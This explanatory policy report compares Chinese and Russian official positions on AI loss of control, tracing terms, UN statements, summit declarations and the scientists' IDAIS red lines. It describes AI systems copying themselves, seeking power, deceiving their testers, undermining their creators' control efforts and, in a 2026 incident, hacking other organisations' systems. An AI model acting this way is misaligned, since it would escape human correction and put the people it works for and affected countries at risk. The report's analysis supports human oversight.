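# Chinese and Russian official positions on AI loss of control

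## What loss of control means and what cooperation would require

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Chinese officials have warned of it by name. Russia's president has warned of something close to it, AI that magnifies human mistakes and malice. The practical question is whether Beijing or Moscow would act on these warnings and help stop an AI system that had escaped its developer and spread to servers in several countries.

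Parts of that scenario have already happened. In July 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. These incidents are central to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. A runaway AI, meaning a system operating outside its developer's control, for example on other people's servers, would be harder to deal with. A pause at the developer would not stop the copies, and some of the servers might be in countries whose governments distrust the one asking for help.

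Neither government has promised that help in its general warnings. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called in September 2026 for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Vladimir Putin may have been describing a different danger in November. He told a Moscow-backed AI conference that AI with unlimited access to information systems can multiply the effects of human error and malicious acts, according to Life.ru's *Путин предупредил о способности ИИ усиливать ошибки и злой умысел людей* (2026).

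### What counts as loss of control

Under this definition, loss of control means that an AI system is doing something nobody directed and nobody can readily make it stop. Several more familiar problems meet only one of these conditions or neither. If someone misuses an AI system to break into a hospital's network, the system is following that person's instructions, and stopping the harm means finding the person. A fault in ordinary software can cause great damage that nobody intended, but engineers can usually switch the program off or restore the last working version.

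Political control over content is also a separate issue. If a chatbot gives a Chinese user a forbidden answer about Tiananmen, censorship has failed, but the chatbot's maker can still retrain or withdraw it. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until around ChatGPT's release in late 2022. An older Chinese document on AI safety may therefore not be about machines escaping human control at all.

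Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A criminal could order an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to copy itself from machine to machine, and the copies might go on spreading after the criminal's arrest. That would start as misuse and end as loss of control. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Police dealing with misuse need a suspect, while engineers dealing with loss of control need to know how the system spreads and what stops it. Putin's November warning concerned human error and malice, and a government could take both very seriously and still have no plan for a system that no one is directing.

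### The Chinese words 失控 and 可控

Chinese officials use two words that share the character for control, 控. 失控 (*shikong*) means loss of control, and 可控 (*kekong*) means controllable. The two words have different histories in Chinese policy, though they look like opposites.

The fullest treatment of 失控 (loss of control) is *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) posted in January 2026. Its author, the military-law scholar Li Qiang, found no established definition of the word as applied to AI in Chinese writing. People define control first and call whatever falls short of it 失控. Li distinguished two senses of the word. In one, a machine does not work according to set rules or human wishes. In the other, people have lost the ability to operate and manage it. Under Li's proposed definition,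 control is lost if either the system fails to pursue the goals that humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

That "or" makes the definition very broad. Under Li's wording, a warehouse robot that takes a wrong turn counts as a loss of control because it has failed to pursue its owner's goal, even if a worker beside it could stop it immediately. If two governments agreed to warn each other about 失控 in this sense, they would have either many trivial faults to report or a good excuse for treating none of them as significant.

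Li also collected the ways in which Chinese documents already use the word, and they have little in common:

- A 2025 white paper on AI agents applies it to an agent that drifts off its set course, with unpredictable physical results.
- The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260), applies it to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might extract from a model. What gets out of control here is the knowledge, so this is misuse under another name.
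- The same framework also describes an AI system that leaps in intelligence, gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the weapons passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training takes in knowledge with military uses. But only the scenario of a self-copying, power-seeking system clearly matches loss of control as defined above, and an official who says 失控 without elaborating could mean any of the three. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites, has likewise noted that the Chinese have many definitions of the term. English usage is not settled either. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) set out to redefine the phrase in *Reframing AI loss of control*, as academics, AI companies and governments were all using it.

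Li's proposed solution borrows from international law. Under the test of "overall control", a state controls an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan its military actions. The test of "effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggested replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests. This could help to settle who is responsible for damage after an incident. It is less helpful during one, when the urgent question is whether anyone can still stop the system, and a developer that never ordered an attack may be the only party able to end it.

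The term 可控 ("controllable") entered policy through computer hardware. In 2016 Xi Jinping, China's president, complained that other countries still controlled China's core technologies. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) ties this remark to the slogan "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Banking rules from 2014 had already applied the slogan by requiring certain products to rest on Chinese-owned intellectual property and suppliers to deposit their source code with the regulator. Beijing suspended those rules after American protests but kept the slogan. Under Article 4 of the binding security rules in DigiChina's *Interim Security Review Measures for Network Products and Services* (2017), reviewers checked "controllability" by asking, among other things, whether outsiders could illegally control or interrupt a product, whether its supply chain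 was safe, and whether a supplier could exploit its customers' dependence.

No official document had yet defined "controllable" in detail, according to a law-firm note carried by Conventus Law (2017). The note reported that Zhao Zeliang, of China's internet regulator, explained the term as users' control over their own information and equipment, plus protection against suppliers who abuse a monopoly. The surrounding laws aimed to keep foreign powers out of Chinese networks and secure the state's own power to monitor them. Read with those laws, "controllable" in 2017 largely meant domestically made and under state authority.

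So the word was about a different question, who holds control. An American system that its maker could switch off at any moment would be under human control but still fail a test of this kind, while a Chinese model that often ignored its instructions might do well on the parts about ownership and supply.

China's official use of "controllable" has changed little since 2017. That year's AI plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for "safe, reliable, and controllable development" and listed risks involving jobs, privacy, law and international relations. Xi (2026) used the same three Chinese adjectives in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a keynote speech in Shanghai, so their presence is no evidence of a new worry. The newer element was a phrase near the end of the speech about measures to forestall 失控 (loss of control). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute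 for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identified it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Arcesati took it to mean AI systems misbehaving, but said it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (whether a system's goals match its makers' intentions) as foreign safety researchers do.

### Russian usage

Russian has several equivalents, though the examples come from the press and experts, not from state documents. Journalists write *утрата контроля* or *потеря контроля* for "loss of control". Lenta.ru's *В России оценили риски утраты контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) uses both in reporting the views of Alexander Kugaevskikh, a software academic at ITMO University. He thought the fears of leading developers were poorly founded, because humans could keep control of a neural network's behaviour even if its reasoning became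 too complex for them to follow. The argument has some merit, since people control many things they don't understand, but it is weaker for a system that can hide what it is doing, because an overseer has to notice bad behaviour before correcting it.

The state broadcaster's site has also used the phrase *выход из-под контроля*, "getting out from under control". *Может вырваться из рук* (Попов, 2026), published there, quotes the industry figure Olga Uskova, who compared an AI system that breaks its restrictions to a drill that slips from a mechanic's hands and kills a cat. In this comparison, the AI is a tool and whoever held it is at fault, so loss of control is again a kind of accident.

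### Five steps of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on loss of control in ways that differ enormously in cost. Five steps cover most of the range.

1. **A shared statement.** Governments put their names to the same description of the danger, as China and others did in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. This costs little and obliges no one to act.
2. **A standing dialogue.** Officials meet on a regular schedule, learn what the other side worries about, and know whom to call.
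3. **Notice of incidents.** One government tells another that something has gone wrong. Both need to have agreed what is serious enough to report, and the sender has to be willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel for this purpose in September 2026.
4. **Exchange of technical facts.** The governments share which system is involved, how it spreads, where it is running and what stops it. The same facts can expose weaknesses in a company's model or a country's networks.
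5. **Coordinated action.** Authorities in several countries shut down servers, block traffic or cut off accounts at roughly the same time. They need legal power over the companies concerned, and they need to believe that the request is genuine.

Notification, technical exchange and coordinated action make up operational cooperation, the kind that would matter in a real incident. Governments do not have to take the steps in order. Two states with no joint statement might still warn each other if the same system was damaging both.

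Technical facts matter because a runaway AI could look like an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate strike. A warning that "our model has escaped" would not settle the matter on its own, because an attacker could send the same message. Coordinated action also has a physical limit. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies, and closing a few data centres may not be enough.

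Even hopeful proposals tend not to include joint shutdowns. None of the measures that the Center for American Progress recommended before the September talks would oblige either government to switch anything off. It proposed an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents. It also wanted the American side to give the Chinese a technical briefing on the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

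Diplomats call talks between government officials Track 1, talks that bring officials and outside experts together Track 1.5, and talks between experts alone Track 2. Track 2 participants can test ideas but cannot commit their governments. The best-known Track 2 series on AI and security, between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington, has held 14 rounds since October 2019. Its participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they understood each other (Brookings, 2025), so they began writing glossaries. Li's entry on 失控 is part of that effort, but it is an expert's proposal and does not bind Chinese officials.

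### How much weight a statement can bear

A government's behavior in past incidents is the best evidence of how it would behave in a new one. If there is no such record, the ranking of written and spoken sources depends on the question. Laws and binding regulations are the best evidence of what companies and officials must do, followed by the technical standards that regulators apply, ministry documents, leaders' speeches, and finally experts' remarks. A leader's speech is the best evidence of where policy is heading.

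Chinese laws can be weaker than they look, because they often begin as vague policy that later regulations make concrete, and some provisions are never made concrete. Singer and Sheehan give the example of a 2022 rule that recommendation algorithms must "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. Technical standards can be more revealing. When China regulated generative AI in 2023, TC260's detailed documents made it clearer to developers how to comply. But TC260 also issues guidance that is not law, such as its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version.

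Interpreting ministry documents and government plans requires considering who wrote them and why. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the 2017 AI plan to a Santa's list and thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan, since officials had spent political capital on it and money would follow. The order in which ministries sign a regulation is another clue, because it reflects their influence.

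A spokesperson's answer carries much less weight than a plan. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the day before Guo called for safeguards against AI getting out of control, Guo responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering". The two answers are compatible, but quoting only one would misrepresent Beijing's position.

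Leaders' speeches carry more authority, provided the wording is available. The full text of Xi's July keynote is available in Chinese and English, but outsiders have only summaries of his January remarks to party leaders. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) presented the warning in those remarks that technology must not "spiral out of control" as one about AI, while Arcesati read it as covering future technologies in general. In August 2026, three months before the conference speech, Putin said he was not afraid of threats from AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил, что не боится угроз от ИИ-технологий* (2026). A short news report of either Putin remark is weak evidence of Russian policy.

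Experts' remarks don't commit a government to anything, but in China they can be an early sign of policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading thinkers, and not only Xi, help to shape Chinese policy. Where a remark appears also matters. China Daily reported that the internet regulator published on its own website a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the aim of China's framework had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. That suggests the regulator was at least comfortable with his reading. Kugaevskikh's and Uskova's comments to Russian media have no comparable official backing and are poor evidence of what the Kremlin would do.

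## Beijing's position: human control and rules made through the United Nations

Chinese diplomats were asking for AI to stay under human control by July 2023, three years before Xi Jinping's first known use of 失控 (loss of control) about AI. When they do, they have usually also asked for governments to write the rules together, with the United Nations (UN) at the centre, and for the United States to stop restricting other countries' access to AI technology.

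Readers who see only the safety passages in Chinese statements can misjudge what China is proposing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of these passages. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo quotes Xi correctly but leaves out Chinese complaints about technology barriers, including the one in the next sentence of his speech.

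### Zhang Jun's stop button

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. Zhang Jun spoke for China. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), he wanted countries to set up ways to warn about AI risks and respond to them, and to make sure that risks "beyond human control" never arise. He also asked that AI systems be tested throughout their life cycle, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments".

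Zhang said leading technology firms should avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. This request for restraint at the development stage appears in neither the initiative China published three months later nor Xi's 2026 speech.

The UN Security Council's English meeting record has Zhang saying "pause button", where the Chinese mission's English version has "stop button". The Chinese record, UN Security Council (2023), has 停止键 ("stop button"). The error could have misled readers at the time, because an open letter in March 2023 had called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and "pause" made Zhang sound sympathetic to it. He was talking about being able to switch a system off, which is compatible with building more systems.

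Zhang didn't say who would press the button. That matters little if the system runs on one company's servers, but a runaway AI might be running in several countries, each with its own police and courts, and no agency can act for "mankind" in all of them.

In the same speech Zhang attacked American technology policy, though the English versions soften it. He opposed 小院高墙 ("small yard, high fence"), American officials' own phrase for strict controls on a short list of technologies. Both English versions translate this as "exclusive clubs", which loses the reference. Zhang also accused 个别发达国家, which can mean one developed country or a few, of obstructing others' progress to stay dominant. The UN translators chose "certain developed countries", while the Chinese mission chose "a certain developed country", which almost certainly means the United States.

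### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China the day before. Chinese officials had presumably already drafted the text by then, but its clauses against technology barriers applied directly to the new restrictions.

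The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks "R&D entities" (developers) to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also asks governments to promote testing according to risk level and to manage AI in tiers. It makes developers responsible for keeping control but doesn't address what anyone should do if they fail. The Chinese text doesn't use the word 失控 (loss of control).

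The Initiative is more specific about equality, stating that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The words "social system" rule out excluding a country for being a one-party state. The Initiative also opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a common Chinese term for American sanctions and export controls.

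The Chinese text differs from the official English in two ways:

- **It is angrier.** The Chinese twice uses 恶意 ("maliciously"), once about obstructing other countries' AI development and once about cutting the supply chain. The English drops the word both times.
- **It has an extra obligation.** Whoever supplies AI products abroad should obey the host country's laws and also 接受他国法律管辖, accept its legal jurisdiction. The English keeps only the part about obeying the laws.

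The missing obligation could matter in an emergency, such as a Chinese company's model causing damage on servers in Brazil. If the company had accepted Brazilian jurisdiction, it would have to answer to Brazilian regulators and courts. A statement of principles can't create that jurisdiction, but a foreign government could reasonably quote the Chinese version to Beijing.

The Initiative is more cautious about institutions than summaries of it suggest. It supports *discussions* within the UN framework on establishing an international body to govern AI. It calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach, and full respect for differences in national policy. Consensus protects each government from rules it dislikes, but it also lets one reluctant government delay the others. Such delay is tolerable when governments are drafting principles, but much less so when an uncontrolled AI system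 is spreading.

Beijing has treated the Initiative as its standing position. Zhang sent it to the UN Secretary-General within days and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Two years later, the Chinese government submitted the same text to a UN panel on science and technology for development in *Contribution by China* (2025).

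### Bletchley and the argument over inviting China

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and its invitation to China was controversial within the governing party. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, to object. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that other critics likened the invitation to appeasement. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She also argued that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, this might well be true, but Sunak was still right to invite China.

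Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening. But Britain didn't list China among the "like-minded" participants in the second day's ministerial meeting, and China was missing from the official photograph. The next day, Wu's ministry announced that he had attended the meeting (The Japan Times, 2023).

Wu told the summit that China was willing to talk to all sides about AI regulation, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that his delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say. Wu's appeal to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies "on open source terms" closely matched the Initiative, which was then two weeks old. China therefore promoted its own programme at Bletchley as well as signing the summit's declaration.

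*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that the most capable general-purpose models may pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities. It describes the possible harm as "serious, even catastrophic". It was significant that China and the United States endorsed this together in 2023. But "issues of control" is a mild phrase that covers anything from a chatbot misreading a request to a system that nobody can shut down.

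Accounts differ on how many countries endorsed the declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) reports 28 countries plus the European Union, which matches the published list. New Zealand joined in October 2024, which probably explains why MIRI counts thirty. The declaration lists the countries represented but has no individual signatures, so "signing for China" means that Wu represented China.

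The declaration committed the states that endorsed it to very little. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of advanced AI, to support a research network and to keep talking. Each would build its own policies according to its national circumstances. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, qualifying what governments might do. No government agreed to report an incident, share technical facts about it or help shut a system down. Truss's objection was therefore somewhat misplaced, since the declaration contained almost no commitments that China could break.

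### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that mostly repeated the Bletchley commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. China was not one of the ten, but this is weak evidence of its views because the declaration came from a leaders' session for a small group. A wider ministers' statement followed the next day. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement, which is stronger evidence.

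Two months later China hosted its own conference, which ended with the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). The declaration called for promoting AI development while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", almost the same four qualities the Initiative lists.

China then signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was about sustainable and inclusive AI, which is close to what Beijing had been asking for since 2023. China and the United States reportedly both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, another general text with voluntary commitments.

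China seems more willing to sign broad texts that mention development than narrower ones on safety, though it did sign the Bletchley Declaration. A few signatures are weak evidence of a pattern, and signing or declining to sign these texts doesn't show whether China would help in an emergency.

### Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang and a new organisation

Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned more sharply at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He offered to discuss robust rules with all countries under the UN framework. MIRI takes the English from a video of the speech, and the awkward phrasing suggests a live interpreter, so the exact wording is not very reliable.

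Ding described the threat as a race between countries. A race can make loss of control more likely, because developers who fear falling behind have less time for testing. But a government worried mainly about the race might want the other side to slow down or share its technology, without being particularly interested in what happens after a system escapes.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". He was worried that a handful of states and firms would keep the technology to themselves as an "exclusive game", and he complained about a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent. The speech came days after the Trump administration had published a plan for light regulation. News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation* preserves a news report of the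 speech.

One of the two proposals Li brought, according to Geopolitechs (2025), was the Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for a widely recognised framework for AI safety and asked countries to share information on AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. This is closer to operational cooperation than anything in the 2023 Initiative, but the plan is a list of proposals and does not bind any country, including China.

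Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to DW. Xi announced the next day that the organisation had "come into being", though signing an agreement does not in itself create a body with staff and procedures.

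In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

### Xi Jinping names loss of control

Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* pointed out that the choice of speaker was itself a signal, coming amid retaliatory American and Chinese cybersecurity measures aimed at advanced models.

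The phrase about loss of control was new for Xi, but much of the surrounding language was old. Official wording on control developed as follows:

| Date | Speaker or text | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang | 不发生超出人类掌控的风险 | "risks beyond human control do not occur" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always remains under human control" |
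| March 2026 | Defence Ministry | 防止失控 | "avoid technological runaway" |
| July 2026 | Xi | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" |
| July 2026 | Xi | 防范失控 | "forestall loss of control" |

The 2023 Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech use identical Chinese words for keeping AI under human control, although the English versions differ slightly. The Initiative made developers responsible for ensuring that control, while Xi linked it to laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are mostly work for governments. This is a step towards treating loss of control as something that might need a public response.

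Zhang had already used Xi's term for early warning, 风险预警, in 2023, but Xi's "emergency response" (应急响应) is more specific than Zhang's general word for a response. Xi gave no design for either system and did not say whether countries would run them separately or together. He spoke in Chinese of *promoting* the building of these systems, which is softer than "put in place" in the English translation. He gave a number for only one early-warning system, MAZU, which forecasts dangerous weather and which China promised to bring to 30 countries.

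The official English translation also loses some of the meaning of the sentence containing "loss of control" (失控). In Chinese, the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control, and the more precisely they must judge the extent of regulation (监管治理的尺度). The translation's "precise and effective" governance sounds like a call for stronger rules, but the Chinese can equally be read as a caution against regulating too much.

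The English translation of another passage departs further from the Chinese. In English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese phrase, 发展和安全并重, means giving development and security equal weight. That formula was already in the Initiative, so a foreign reader could think Beijing had moved towards safety when its stated balance had not changed. The imagery did become more optimistic, from Zhang's fear of a runaway wild horse to Xi's wish for a fine steed that gallops fast and steadily.

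Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin had used 失控 before Xi, in March 2026, when discussing military AI. Answering a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, he was concerned that algorithms would decide who lives and dies. This is a different problem from a system escaping human control, because a commander who hands such decisions to a machine gives up control voluntarily. China has no plan to keep AI out of its armed forces. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

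Still, Xi's use of the word matters because Chinese officials have good reason to adopt their leader's wording, while an ambassador's can be dropped after one speech. Guo Jiakun's call in September for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" is consistent with this, although one press answer is weak evidence that ministries have begun to plan for loss of control.

### The conditions around control

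Beijing's commitment to open source is hard to reconcile with its demand for control. The Initiative favours both, and so did Xi, who encouraged open source in the first of his four main points and insisted on human control in the second. But once a developer has released an open-weight model, it cannot shut down copies that others are running. Chinese officials could answer that openness prevents a few companies from monopolising the technology and lets outsiders find faults. It might also help in an emergency, since responders could study the model without waiting for its developer. The Chinese statements do not discuss the conflict.

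China's position on export controls has barely changed in three years. Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He was indirectly criticizing American restrictions, and PBS put the criticism in its headline.

The disagreement is partly about what makes AI safer. An American official could argue that limiting China's supply of advanced chips leaves fewer developers able to build a system that escapes. Beijing sees the same restriction as a violation of an equal right to develop and a reason for Chinese companies to hurry. None of the Chinese statements makes help in an emergency conditional on lifting the controls, but they make it likely that Chinese diplomats will raise the controls in any wider negotiation on AI safety.

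China has also consistently supported a role for the UN, from Zhang's backing for its "central coordinating role" to Xi's call to recognise its importance. Beijing argues, fairly, that an AI system can harm countries that had no part in building it, and that those countries have a seat at the UN but were mostly absent from Bletchley. The UN also suits China because it can expect support there from developing countries that want technology and training.

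WAICO complicates this position. China founded and hosts it, and Fortune (2026) reported that it is seen as a response to the United States. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, and in his speech he mainly promised training and applications: 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. These could help governments that have few AI specialists, but they don't provide a procedure for stopping a runaway system. In September 2026, China agreed directly with Washington on a way to exchange warnings about serious AI incidents.

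## Chinese scientists' position: red lines that no AI system may cross

Senior Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. They have listed things no AI system should be able to do, and some have asked governments to prepare to shut down every copy of a system that crosses one of these red lines. They made most of these proposals through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western experts that end in joint statements. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Bengio both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

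### Ditchley, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

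IDAIS (2023) called on governments to define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, "including all copies". It also called on them to cooperate in building and preserving the ability to shut such systems down. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, released 13 days earlier, had not specified what should happen if developers lost control of a system. The statements from Beijing and Venice the following year are less direct about stopping a system that has already escaped.

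Shutting down every copy requires knowing where the copies are. The signatories therefore proposed mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and government monitoring of large data centres. Mandatory registration is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's support for open source, and anyone who downloaded a model for a bad purpose would presumably not register it. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

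### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The second meeting produced an actual list of red lines. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who has also won the Turing Award, and two well-connected figures at Tsinghua, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed.

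IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The signatories left how to test for breaches to later work, but the wording gives a fair idea of what would count as a breach.

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should be unable to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly agreed to this and taken part. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. An obvious breach would be a copy running on a server where nobody had put it. Improvement is harder to judge, because an engineer might approve an AI system's changes without understanding them.
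- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Warning signs would include a system acquiring money, accounts or computing power that its task didn't require. "Unduly" is vague, though, since a system hired to win customers is supposed to gain some influence.
- **Help with weapons.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Testers can compare what people manage with the model and without it. This line is mainly about misuse.
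- **Cyberattack.** No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The damage may be easy to see, but investigators would have to work out whether a person had directed the attack.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. One sign would be a model that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. A model that deceived its testers successfully would also make their results on the other four lines worthless.

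The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an *ability*, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without having harmed anyone. This gives an early warning, but it also means a model can cross a line through ordinary technical progress.

Under the signatories' proposal, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries would adopt matching rules, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. Beijing seems unlikely to agree to this readily, since the Initiative calls for consensus, respect for national differences and an end to technology barriers.

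Some Chinese researchers have since worked on the missing tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines and early-warning signs for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. A companion report describes tests of 18 models against the framework, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation that co-wrote the framework.

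### Venice, September 2024: preparing for an emergency

In Venice, the group turned to what governments should have ready before an accident. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed again, as did BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts at home. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together, and an international body would bring them together and see that states adopted a minimum set of measures:

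- Developers would register their models and disclose information about them.
- Authorities and experts would set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and keep a list of verified safety practices up to date.
- States would adopt tripwires, which the statement doesn't define but which usually means test results or events, agreed in advance, that trigger a response.

A second set of proposals covers the period before an emergency. Models below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at or near a red line, would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release.

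The signatories also wanted funds for research into verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI systems. Possible methods included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The Venice statement is much closer to operational cooperation than anything in the Chinese government's 2023 Initiative, but it doesn't settle how quickly one state would have to warn another, or who could order a shutdown across borders. The government's 2025 action plan later mentioned sharing threat information and emergency response, but not registration, tripwires or safety cases.

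The scientists also asked states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Chinese diplomats, however, tend to raise safety and American technology restrictions in the same speech.

### Shanghai 2025 and London 2026

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, but the Shanghai statement warned that some systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu signed it, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry.

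The signatories asked for safety assurances from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines, verifiable by outsiders, for actions that AI must never take. Inspectors may be able to check the evidence an action leaves, whereas an ability can go unnoticed if nobody runs the right test. But responders have less time if they wait until an AI has acted.

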